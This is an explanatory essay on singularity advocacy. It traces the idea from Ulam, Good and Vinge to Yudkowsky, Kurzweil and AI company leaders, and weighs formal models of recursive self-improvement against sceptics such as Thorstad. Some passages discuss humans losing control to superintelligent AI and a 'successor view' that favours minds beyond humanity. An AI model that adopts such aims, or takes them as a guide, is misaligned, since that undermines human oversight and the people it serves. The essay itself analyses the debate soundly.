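# What singularity advocates claim about self-improving AI, the end of human control and the purpose of AI progress

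## What singularity advocates claim, and where the claims came from

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence so fast that history fundamentally changes. The idea goes back to the 1950s. For most of the time since then, it was discussed mainly by a few mathematicians, science-fiction writers and small societies of enthusiasts, but in 2025 and 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began using the word about their own work. Many people who expect a singularity fear it, but singularity advocates expect it and think people should bring it about.

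Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. The definition doesn't specify a speed, so each round might add less than the one before, or the gains might come steadily for decades. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which the gains accelerate rapidly. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes self-improvement as the mechanism, the explosion as the process, and the singularity as the end state.

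Advocates make three claims:

- The growth claim: recursive self-improvement will produce an intelligence explosion.
- The end-of-control claim: humans will afterwards no longer direct the course of history.
- The purpose claim: there is a good reason to bring this about.

Singularity advocates disagree about the purpose of AI progress. On the human-benefit view, it is meant to bring people health, abundance, knowledge and survival. On the successor view, it is for the sake of greater minds that come after humans, or of intelligence in the universe at large. The roboticist Hans Moravec held all three claims and took the successor view. In a 1988 book, he expected intelligent machines to leave humans behind and thought of them as humanity's "mind children".

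Many people accept one claim and reject another. I. J. Good, the British mathematician who did most to launch the growth claim, did not think that people had to lose control. Good (1962) wanted the world to end up with a single self-improving "oracle" under United Nations control, because rival machines might come into conflict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil does not expect AIs to take over either, because in his vision of the singularity, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2007) described it, humans will have augmented themselves with machine intelligence. Whether his view contradicts the end-of-control claim depends on whether the augmented beings still count as human.

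Others accept the claims about growth and the end of human control but want the project stopped. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known example. Someone can also share many advocates' purpose, wanting AI for cures and cheap energy, but expect progress to be gradual and people to stay in charge.

So evidence may support one claim without supporting the other two. A measurement showing that AI has sped up AI research bears on the growth claim, but it doesn't show who would be in charge afterwards or whether any of it is desirable.

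### Three meanings of "singularity"

Some of the confusion arises because people use "singularity" to mean different things. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted these meanings into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

The first school, accelerating change, holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, the school holds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict when new technologies will arrive. Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil in this school and, with a question mark, the futurist Alvin Toffler.

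The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge instead described the singularity as a horizon past which prediction fails. On this view, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so a world with smarter minds in it would differ in kind. A stronger version of the claim holds that the future past that point is completely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least that smart, just as predicting where the chess computer Deep Blue would move requires playing at its level.

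Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in the intelligence explosion school. This school argues that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of the claim, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, and superintelligence arrives before physical limits stop the process.

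Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three theses together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, a forecast might extend Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099. Vinge's strong horizon thesis, that nobody can say anything about what lies beyond the singularity, rules this forecast out. On the strong explosion thesis the forecast is too slow, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. The strong horizon thesis also implies that advocates can't say whether what lies beyond the singularity will be good.

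Mathematicians use "singularity" in a different sense. In a finite-time singularity, a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth, however fast, never does this, and none of the three core claims requires it.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological progress is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician by his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers usually attribute the line to von Neumann, but Ulam did not put it in quotation marks, and it may be his own summary. Just before it, Ulam does quote von Neumann, who worried that humanity might lose its interest in science. Ulam does not mention machines smarter than people in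 the passage.

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by stating that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote his famous paragraph on the explosion almost always leave this sentence out. The omission matters because the sentence gives a purpose for building the machine, which makes Good an advocate as well as a forecaster. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century,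 but nobody did.

Vinge (2005) traced his first statement of the idea to an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The version that spread was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. In it, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for four routes: computers that "wake up", networks that do so, links between people and computers so close that the users become superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The last two start from human beings, so a singularity in Vinge's sense need not involve a freestanding AI.

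Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. He also thought Good had not taken his argument far enough, because a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge thus added the claim that human control would end to the earlier claim about growth, but not the claim about the purpose of AI progress. He thought economic and military competition made the singularity impossible to prevent if it was possible at all, named extinction as one possible outcome, and admitted that he would sometimes prefer to view these events from a distance of a thousand years.

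### The word "singularitarian"

People who did want a singularity found one another among the Extropians, a loose movement of the late 1980s and 1990s. In a glossary of terms the movement coined, More (2001) defined an Extropian as someone who seeks to overcome human limits, live indefinitely and become more intelligent. A cover story in The Observer (1995) described a mixture of libertarian economics, cryonics, Nietzsche and comic books, with T-shirts, a special handshake and a taste for upbeat new names. Max More was originally Max O'Connor. Another member, who went by Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity.

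In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a singularitarian as an activist as well as a believer, someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and works to that end. The singularity had to be a natural event, regardless of any private religious meaning people attached to it, and it had to be for everybody. Someone who hoped to be the first to upload their mind to a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify, but someone who expected the singularity to exterminate humanity could, provided they expected to die too.

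The definition did not require a particular motive, so advocates could be driven by altruism, curiosity or a wish for godhood. The movement therefore agreed on the singularity without having to agree on its purpose. Yudkowsky wanted it to happen "as fast as possible" because he saw it as humanity's best chance of survival.

The word's meaning later broadened again. Kurzweil uses it for anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life, which can include people who are horrified by it. An entry on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, credits Plus with coining the word and notes how far later usage has drifted from the activist sense.

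### How Yudkowsky changed sides

In *The Plan to Singularity*, written at about the same time as his principles, Yudkowsky said he intended to spend his life bringing about that future. He then co-founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. He planned to reach that future through "seed AI", his term for an AI that can understand and rewrite its own design, and so get better at improving itself as well as at particular tasks.

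Yudkowsky was at first sure that a superintelligent mind would also be supremely ethical, but he began to doubt this within months of the Institute's founding. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he still expected AI to pass the human level very quickly and go far beyond it, but he now thought designers had to build in benevolence, and that the potential benefit and harm were both unlimited. He also thought it unwise to assume that anyone could restrain such a system by force. A later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, which is quite different from how the Institute described its aim in 2000. The Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yudkowsky became the leading opponent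 of building the superintelligent AI he had originally set out to create.

He kept the growth claim throughout, and it made his later position more urgent, since a fast intelligence explosion would leave little time to correct a badly designed system. He gave up the belief that greater intelligence would bring good values, and with it his case for hurrying.

### Kurzweil, the companies and who counts as an advocate now

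Kurzweil did more than anyone else to popularize the idea. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He clearly advocates the singularity, mostly for its benefits to humans.

The company leaders are harder to place. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that the takeoff had started. In July 2026 he said that "we are now in the singularity", but he also described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. That description is closer to accelerating change than to Good's explosion, and very different from Vinge's horizon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that humanity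 is only in the foothills of the singularity.

According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, a newsletter article from early 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expected AI "research interns" by September of that year, and the company aimed for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said in September that it had met the intern goal. The article also quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already happening.

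Hubinger's qualifier matters because recursive self-improvement, broadly understood, includes an AI writing much of the code for its successor. Zhang and colleagues, following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, distinguish a weak form, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, from a strong form, in which the system gets better at improving itself. The growth claim requires something like the strong form, and it requires the gains to keep compounding. A company can therefore be right that self-improvement is under way without having shown that an explosion will follow.

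Someone can also announce a singularity without being an advocate. Altman fits the term reasonably well, since he presents the change as good and runs a company that is trying to produce it. Some people at Anthropic fit it less well. Their company both builds these systems and warns about them, which Deep Ganguli, who leads its research on societal impacts, has called "a real tension", according to Transformer. Someone who thinks the explosion will come whatever they do, and who joins a laboratory hoping to make it safer, accepts the growth claim without necessarily thinking that anyone should bring the explosion about, which is closer to Vinge's position in 1993 than to Yudkowsky's in 2000.

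Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is not an advocate, but she takes the companies' ambition seriously and is appalled by it. She has said that the attempt by some of the world's wealthiest firms to automate AI research deserves profane disbelief.

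## The case that self-improving AI will run away

In his 1965 paragraph on the intelligence explosion, Good gave a reason why a clever machine would build a cleverer one, but he didn't explain why the gains should hold up from one machine to the next. Most of the serious work since then has addressed that question.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. With its unstated steps filled in, his argument runs:

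1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine will therefore be better than people at designing machines.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design something better than itself.
5. Its successor can do the same, and so can every machine after that.
6. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion.

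Good did not explain why the machine could improve on itself or why the process would repeat. The philosopher David Chalmers explained both in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasoned that a machine better than humans at design must be able to improve on the best thing humans have designed, which is the machine itself.

That inference is weaker than it looks. Good's machine surpasses any one person, but building it would have taken many people. A machine that outperforms a company's best engineer may still be worse at the job than the whole company, with its thousands of staff and its tools. The natural fix is to run many copies of the machine and give them the same tools. This works as long as copies take few resources, which is usually true of software.

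Good's inference from endless improvement to an explosion is harder to fix, because the gains could keep shrinking. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability, the next 1.5, the next 1.75, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. The machines keep improving forever, but none reaches 2. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but nothing in his paragraph rules out this series.

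### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers set out the argument so that critics could see exactly which claims to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will exist within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades of AI, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. He assumed that nothing, such as a war or a ban, would stop intelligent systems from using their abilities.

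Chalmers's argument for the step from AI to AI+ relies on an extendible method, meaning a way of building intelligence that engineers can easily improve. Machine learning qualifies because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Copying a human brain in software doesn't qualify, because a faithful copy would be about as intelligent as the original and a more faithful one would be no cleverer.

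The growth claim is in the step from AI+ to AI++. If each machine, starting with the first AI+, can build a successor that exceeds it in intelligence by at least as much as it exceeds its own creator, the gains never shrink, and enough steps will reach any level of intelligence. This assumes that the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion to intelligence, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis.

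If the thesis holds and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations bring a hundredfold increase, the sort of multiple Chalmers suggested as a bar for superintelligence. He also described how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, and the total improvement would never exceed about 21 percent. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers.

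Chalmers's best reply was that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can actually build, over perhaps a hundred generations, rather than for all possible minds or all the way to infinity. To refute this version, a critic must show that returns diminish early, not just that they diminish eventually. But the reply shows only that the thesis could hold, and Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers never gave enough evidence that it does.

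Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. It requires only some ability that makes systems better at creating other systems with more of that ability. Programming is a plausible candidate. Other abilities would also explode only if they increased along with programming skill. He thought this was more likely for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. An explosion in programming skill could therefore leave some of the things people most want from AI roughly unchanged.

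### Returns on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast the problem as one of investment. He asked how much an AI gains by working to improve its own thinking, whether by buying more computers, designing faster ones or finding better algorithms. If the returns are high enough, the AI can reinvest them and become more capable each time.

He took the details of his nuclear comparison from the first human-made chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction sustains itself when k, the average number of further neutrons each neutron leads to, is at least 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every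 tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky said that the uranium example proves nothing about minds. But it shows the difference between how much each round of improvement yields and how long the round takes, which Good had not distinguished. An AI that can improve only by waiting for a new chip factory gets its returns slowly, even if they are large, while one that can rewrite its own software or rent more servers may get them in days.

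He then sketched three cases. In a "fizzle", returns are well below the threshold. Many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance, so an AI might get back only the logarithm of what it puts in. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work would return about 7, and reinvesting those 7 would add less than a hundredth of a unit. In a "combustion", returns are just above the threshold, as they arguably have been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate without any one system getting far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky associated this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would eventually double in size every one to twelve months.

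Yudkowsky's main argument for the third case, the explosion, is that an AI could do the equivalent of enlarging its brain, speeding up its neurons and rewriting its brain's basic algorithms. Humans have never been able to do any of these, although they have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing for thousands of years. He added that evolution did not seem to need exponentially more effort to get from earlier hominids to modern humans, which suggests that intelligence does not become drastically harder to improve around the human level.

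The point about reinvestment is a good one because it explains why human history might be a poor guide. The evolutionary evidence is weaker. It concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and the difficulty may be quite different for engineers improving software. Yudkowsky called the size of the returns an open problem and proposed that people write down explicit return curves and test them against history.

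### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, a mathematician who helped to found the theory of machine learning, had already written down one such curve in 1985. The simplest version of his idea starts from chips that double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. Now let AI researchers do the designing, and let them run on the chips they design. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and the total is

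2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The chips are 8 times faster after three and a half years and 16 times faster after three and three-quarters, and by the end of the fourth year their speed has doubled infinitely many times. This is a finite-time singularity, and it requires the researchers to think faster but not any better.

Yudkowsky wrote the series in this form in 1996, as Chalmers notes, and later marked the page obsolete. Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) uses two linked equations that also include money. In one, the research community grows each year by the amount spent on AI researchers multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys. In the other, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the research community, and a community of the starting size doubles computing power per dollar every four years.

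In Solomonoff's model, the research community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any constant budget above zero. His largest budget would buy, in one year at starting prices, the equivalent of the whole human computer science community. With that budget, the community becomes infinite in about four and a half years. With a tenth of it, this takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth, about twenty-one and a half. A budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long, mainly because the price of computing keeps falling.

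Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity and took it as a sign that the equations would stop holding before that date. He expected the research community to grow about a hundredfold. He guessed that hardware matching a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. On that guess, ten thousand such machines would cost a hundred million by 2025, and spending ten million a year from then on would lead to the infinity point around 2036.

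The weakness of the four-year series is its assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling takes 50 percent more research than the last, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of 8 years instead of 4. If each takes twice as much research as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is merely exponential. If the research required more than doubles each time, progress slows down.

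Thorstad cites a study that found the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Over the roughly twenty-one doublings in that period, each doubling took about 15 percent more research than the one before, far below the 100 percent that would cancel the feedback. At that rate, the four years in Solomonoff's example would stretch to about 4.7. The example's most useful lesson is that ideas can become much harder to find without stopping a runaway. But it leaves out the factories. Researchers who think a thousand times faster would still have to wait for somebody to build the machines that make the chips.

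### When AI supplies the research labour

Partly for this reason, recent models usually hold the stock of chips fixed and look at software alone. They borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = d · L^a · A^(1−b)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much AI work it does with a given amount of computing, and dA/dt is how fast that efficiency improves. L is the amount of research labour, and d is a constant for that labour's productivity. The exponent a measures losses from working in parallel. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If a is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only about 41 percent, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. When b is zero, a team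 of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year, and when b is positive, that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

With a fixed human staff and a positive b, this equation gives slowing growth. The picture changes when AI does the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lays out the algebra. The labour available is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so L = C · A. Substituting this into the equation gives

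dA/dt = d · C^a · A^(1+a−b).

Efficiency now appears twice on the right-hand side, once because better software amounts to more researchers and once because it is harder to improve. With C fixed, growth runs away only if the exponent 1 + a − b is greater than 1, which means a is greater than b.

When A doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles too, and their combined output rises by a factor of 2^a. The effort needed for the next percentage gain rises by a factor of 2^b. If a is larger than b, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Solomonoff's series is the special case in which a is 1 and b is 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

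The table shows how A grows for three exponents. In each case, A starts at 1 with a growth rate of 0.693 a year, which would double it in a year if the rate stayed constant.

| Years | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8 | 26 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 16 | 380 |
| 4.8 | 13 | 28 | infinite |

After a year, the three curves are too close to tell apart with real data. By the fourth year, the system with an exponent of 1.3 is doubling every two months, while the one with 0.8 takes about a year and a half to double. Even the slowest curve rises thirteenfold in under five years. An exponent below 1 rules out a runaway but still allows progress that most people would find very fast.

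The claim is that the steep curve may describe a long stretch of progress well before some limit applies. This doesn't require anyone to believe the last cell of the table, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models does. He argues that a true finite-time singularity would also require the time per round of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero.

He also points out that the equation describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Advocates can reasonably treat this as a cautious assumption, since real AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. Solomonoff thought the model might also be too pessimistic about parallel work. In an afterthought to his paper, he suggested that a machine's parts could share everything they knew, whereas human scientists have to talk. Multiplying the machine's capacity by some factor would then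 multiply its scientific output by much more, which would put *a* above 1.

### How large is the exponent?

Researchers can't observe a and b directly, so they infer them by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. They usually summarise the two as the ratio a/b, the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. If the ratio is above 1, progress runs away once AI supplies the labour.

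Davidson and Eth (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They also addressed the objection that training a new model takes months no matter how clever the researchers are. They argued that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so these could keep getting faster. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns for several kinds of software. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, took those results to mean that a runaway remains possible, though the evidence is imperfect and mixed.

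The ratio is very uncertain. In a 2025 forecasting model, Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If a were 0.5, the exponent in the equation would range from 0.25 to 1.36, with a middle value of 1.08. From the starting point in the table, an exponent of 1.08 leads to infinity in about seventeen years, compared with under five for 1.3. So someone who accepts the central estimate, and therefore a runaway, could still expect the runaway to be rather slow.

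A runaway also requires that software still have enough room to improve. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through a case in which a exceeds b by 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about three-quarters as long as the one before. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double about eight and a half times, a nearly 370-fold improvement on the same chips. If software cannot get that much more efficient, the tenfold acceleration will not happen, even though the exponent is well above 1.

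All these figures are based on the assumption that labour is the only scarce input. Whitfill and Wu added a second, the computing power used for experiments, and asked how easily extra labour can replace it. If it can do so easily, the condition for a runaway is unchanged. If not, a growing number of AI researchers must share limited computing power, and growth explodes only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu considered fairly implausible.

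Whitfill and Wu estimated the substitutability from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured it by the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for good substitutes and zero for inputs that cannot replace each other at all. Their basic model gave 2.58. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whether the data support a runaway or practically rule it out therefore depends on that assumption. The result is better evidence of how little is known than of either answer, because it also rests on only 27 observations and on incomplete spending data. Companies rarely publish what they spend on experiments, so Whitfill and Wu applied a single reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024 to every company and year.

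Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold from a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares how much each gain in AI research ability speeds up later research with how fast further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. The speed of current progress doesn't reliably show whether a company has crossed this threshold, because a company below it can move quickly by spending more, and one can cross it before anybody notices an acceleration. The number can also exceed 1 for the whole industry when it is below 1 for every company, because laboratories learn from one another. But in his model the number can fall again as a line of research runs out, so a runaway may be temporary.

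### "AI 2027"

The best-known forecast based on this reasoning is "AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. In March 2027 the company is running 200,000 copies of a system that outperforms the best human programmers. Its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, because the copies are hard to coordinate and have to wait for experiments, but this is enough for OpenBrain to build the next system sooner. By the autumn, it has an AI that is better at research than any human, and progress is tens of times faster than before. Superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

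The scenario requires each system to shorten the wait for the next one, but only over three or four generations, so nothing has to become infinite. This is the modest version of the proportionality thesis that Chalmers was prepared to defend. The scenario already includes substantial losses from parallel work and scarce computing power, so critics who object on those grounds have to argue that the losses are larger than assumed.

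The authors have changed their dates more than once. Kokotajlo's median estimate had already slipped to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared. At the end of 2025 the group released a new model that predicted that coding would be fully automated about three years later than their earlier model had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In the spring of 2026 they moved their estimates earlier by more than a year.

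These revisions are mostly about when AI will be able to take over the research. The labour equation starts from that point, so it cannot predict when it will come. Jack Clark of Anthropic has also made a forecast, putting the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

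## The case that self-improvement will stay limited or gradual

Most sceptics of the growth claim accept that AI can help with AI research, but doubt that the gains will keep accelerating for long enough to produce superintelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case for this view in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only how fast their intelligence would grow after that, and for how long.

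### The burden of proof

Advocates typically expect machines to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, with growth accelerating along the way. Thorstad considers so large a claim improbable from the start, so he wants strong positive evidence for it. He doesn't think it is enough to argue that such growth is possible, or that nothing we know rules it out.

World population shows why Thorstad is wary of extending a trend. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projection Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, evidence that AI progress is accelerating today does not by itself give a reason to expect the acceleration to last through a thousandfold gain.

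Thorstad doesn't think Chalmers supplied a good argument for the proportionality thesis. The main evidence he finds is a remark about Alan Turing. Chalmers suggested that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when researchers had made few of the easy discoveries. Sceptics can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall.

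The example also wrongly equates intelligence with the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was but unable to design a computer. Restating the thesis in terms of design ability alone doesn't help much, because Turing's machines may have had no design ability, and Turing himself may have been far better at design than the average person.

Both criticisms of the Turing example seem right, but defenders no longer depend on it. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), a reply to recent philosophical critics, uses evidence from progress in machine learning. Estimates of the returns to software research are the right kind of evidence, but they vary too widely to settle the question. The proportionality thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Chalmers's 49 generations of 10 percent gains would take 49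 years at one a year, but about four years at one a month.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He treated the speed of progress as the design effort going into AI divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. In one of his models, the AI supplies the effort and recalcitrance falls as the AI gets smarter, so its intelligence approaches infinity within a year and a half. He based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law and advances in software. If capacity doubles every eighteen months with constant effort, each further unit must be taking less effort.

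Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, as the falling productivity of chip research shows. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip also doesn't double the intelligence of the software running on it. In the labour equation, Bostrom's assumption amounts to setting b, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, to zero. The history of chip research undermines that assumption and therefore his eighteen-month figure, but it doesn't rule out a slower runaway.

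Bostrom also listed ways in which a new AI might improve quickly, such as simplifying a software copy of a brain or reading the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad finds several of these plausible but sees no reason to think any would keep working for long. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent.

### Harder ideas and slow steps

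Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

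He thinks AI systems doing research would face this decline too. Part of it comes from how much a human scientist has to learn before reaching the frontier, which machines would handle better. But the rest comes from the problems themselves and would affect any researcher. Even a slow decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

But Solomonoff's example showed that falling productivity doesn't stop a runaway if the research workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Judging by past figures, AIs that designed the chips they ran on would have kept well ahead of the rising difficulty. Drug research looks much less favorable to a runaway, so much depends on whether AI research is more like designing chips or finding drugs.

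Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If engineers can't speed up the steps that take a tenth of a program's running time, the program will never run more than ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. AI development also involves mining, building factories and generating electricity, and a single slow step can hold up the rest.

The time experiments take can also slow self-improvement. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), simulated agents look for discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent wastes fewer tests, but each test takes just as long. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one. Most of that difference follows from the assumed length of the tests,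 but it shows why intelligence would speed up laboratory work less than purely digital work.

A bottleneck of this kind would rule out endless acceleration unless AI could speed up the slow step too, but it would still allow a lot of progress. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of human-rate progress every year, which could be dangerous even though the shape of the curve had not changed.

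Thorstad's fourth objection concerns physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely creates more heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits matter most for hardware, since an explosion in software alone would not require denser chips, though the software would need a great deal of room to improve. Ord lists several ceilings that might stop progress well short of the limits set by physics, including the best possible neural network and the lack of training data on things people know but have never written down. Growth must eventually stop, but nobody knows how far today's systems are from these ceilings, so we can't tell whether it will stop early.

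### More researchers, same chips

The software route also has a bottleneck, because a growing number of AI researchers would have to share the same computing power for experiments. They might make up for this by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. The elasticity of substitution measures how well such research effort can replace computing power.

The table shows how much total research effort rises when the number of researchers grows and computing power stays fixed. It assumes that the two inputs start out equally important and leaves out losses from researchers duplicating one another's work.

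| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.893 | 2.9 | 16 | 325 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing, but when the elasticity is only slightly below 1, the ceiling is so high that researchers might not notice it for years.

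Whitfill and Wu based their elasticity estimate of 2.58 on how AI companies reacted to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies responded by using far more computing per employee, as they would if they could easily replace researchers with computing.

Their second model counts experiments close to the size of the best models instead of raw computing power. Although each calculation became cheaper, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending from wages to computing. If researchers could easily have replaced experiments, companies should have done the opposite, which is why the second estimate came out close to zero.

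The two estimates disagree because the same shift in spending has opposite implications depending on whether experiments became cheaper or more expensive. The second model seems closer to how frontier research works, since results from small models don't always carry over to large ones. It also weakens the reply that better algorithms make experiments more efficient. If companies use the efficiency gains to train larger models, they can't run more near-frontier experiments than before.

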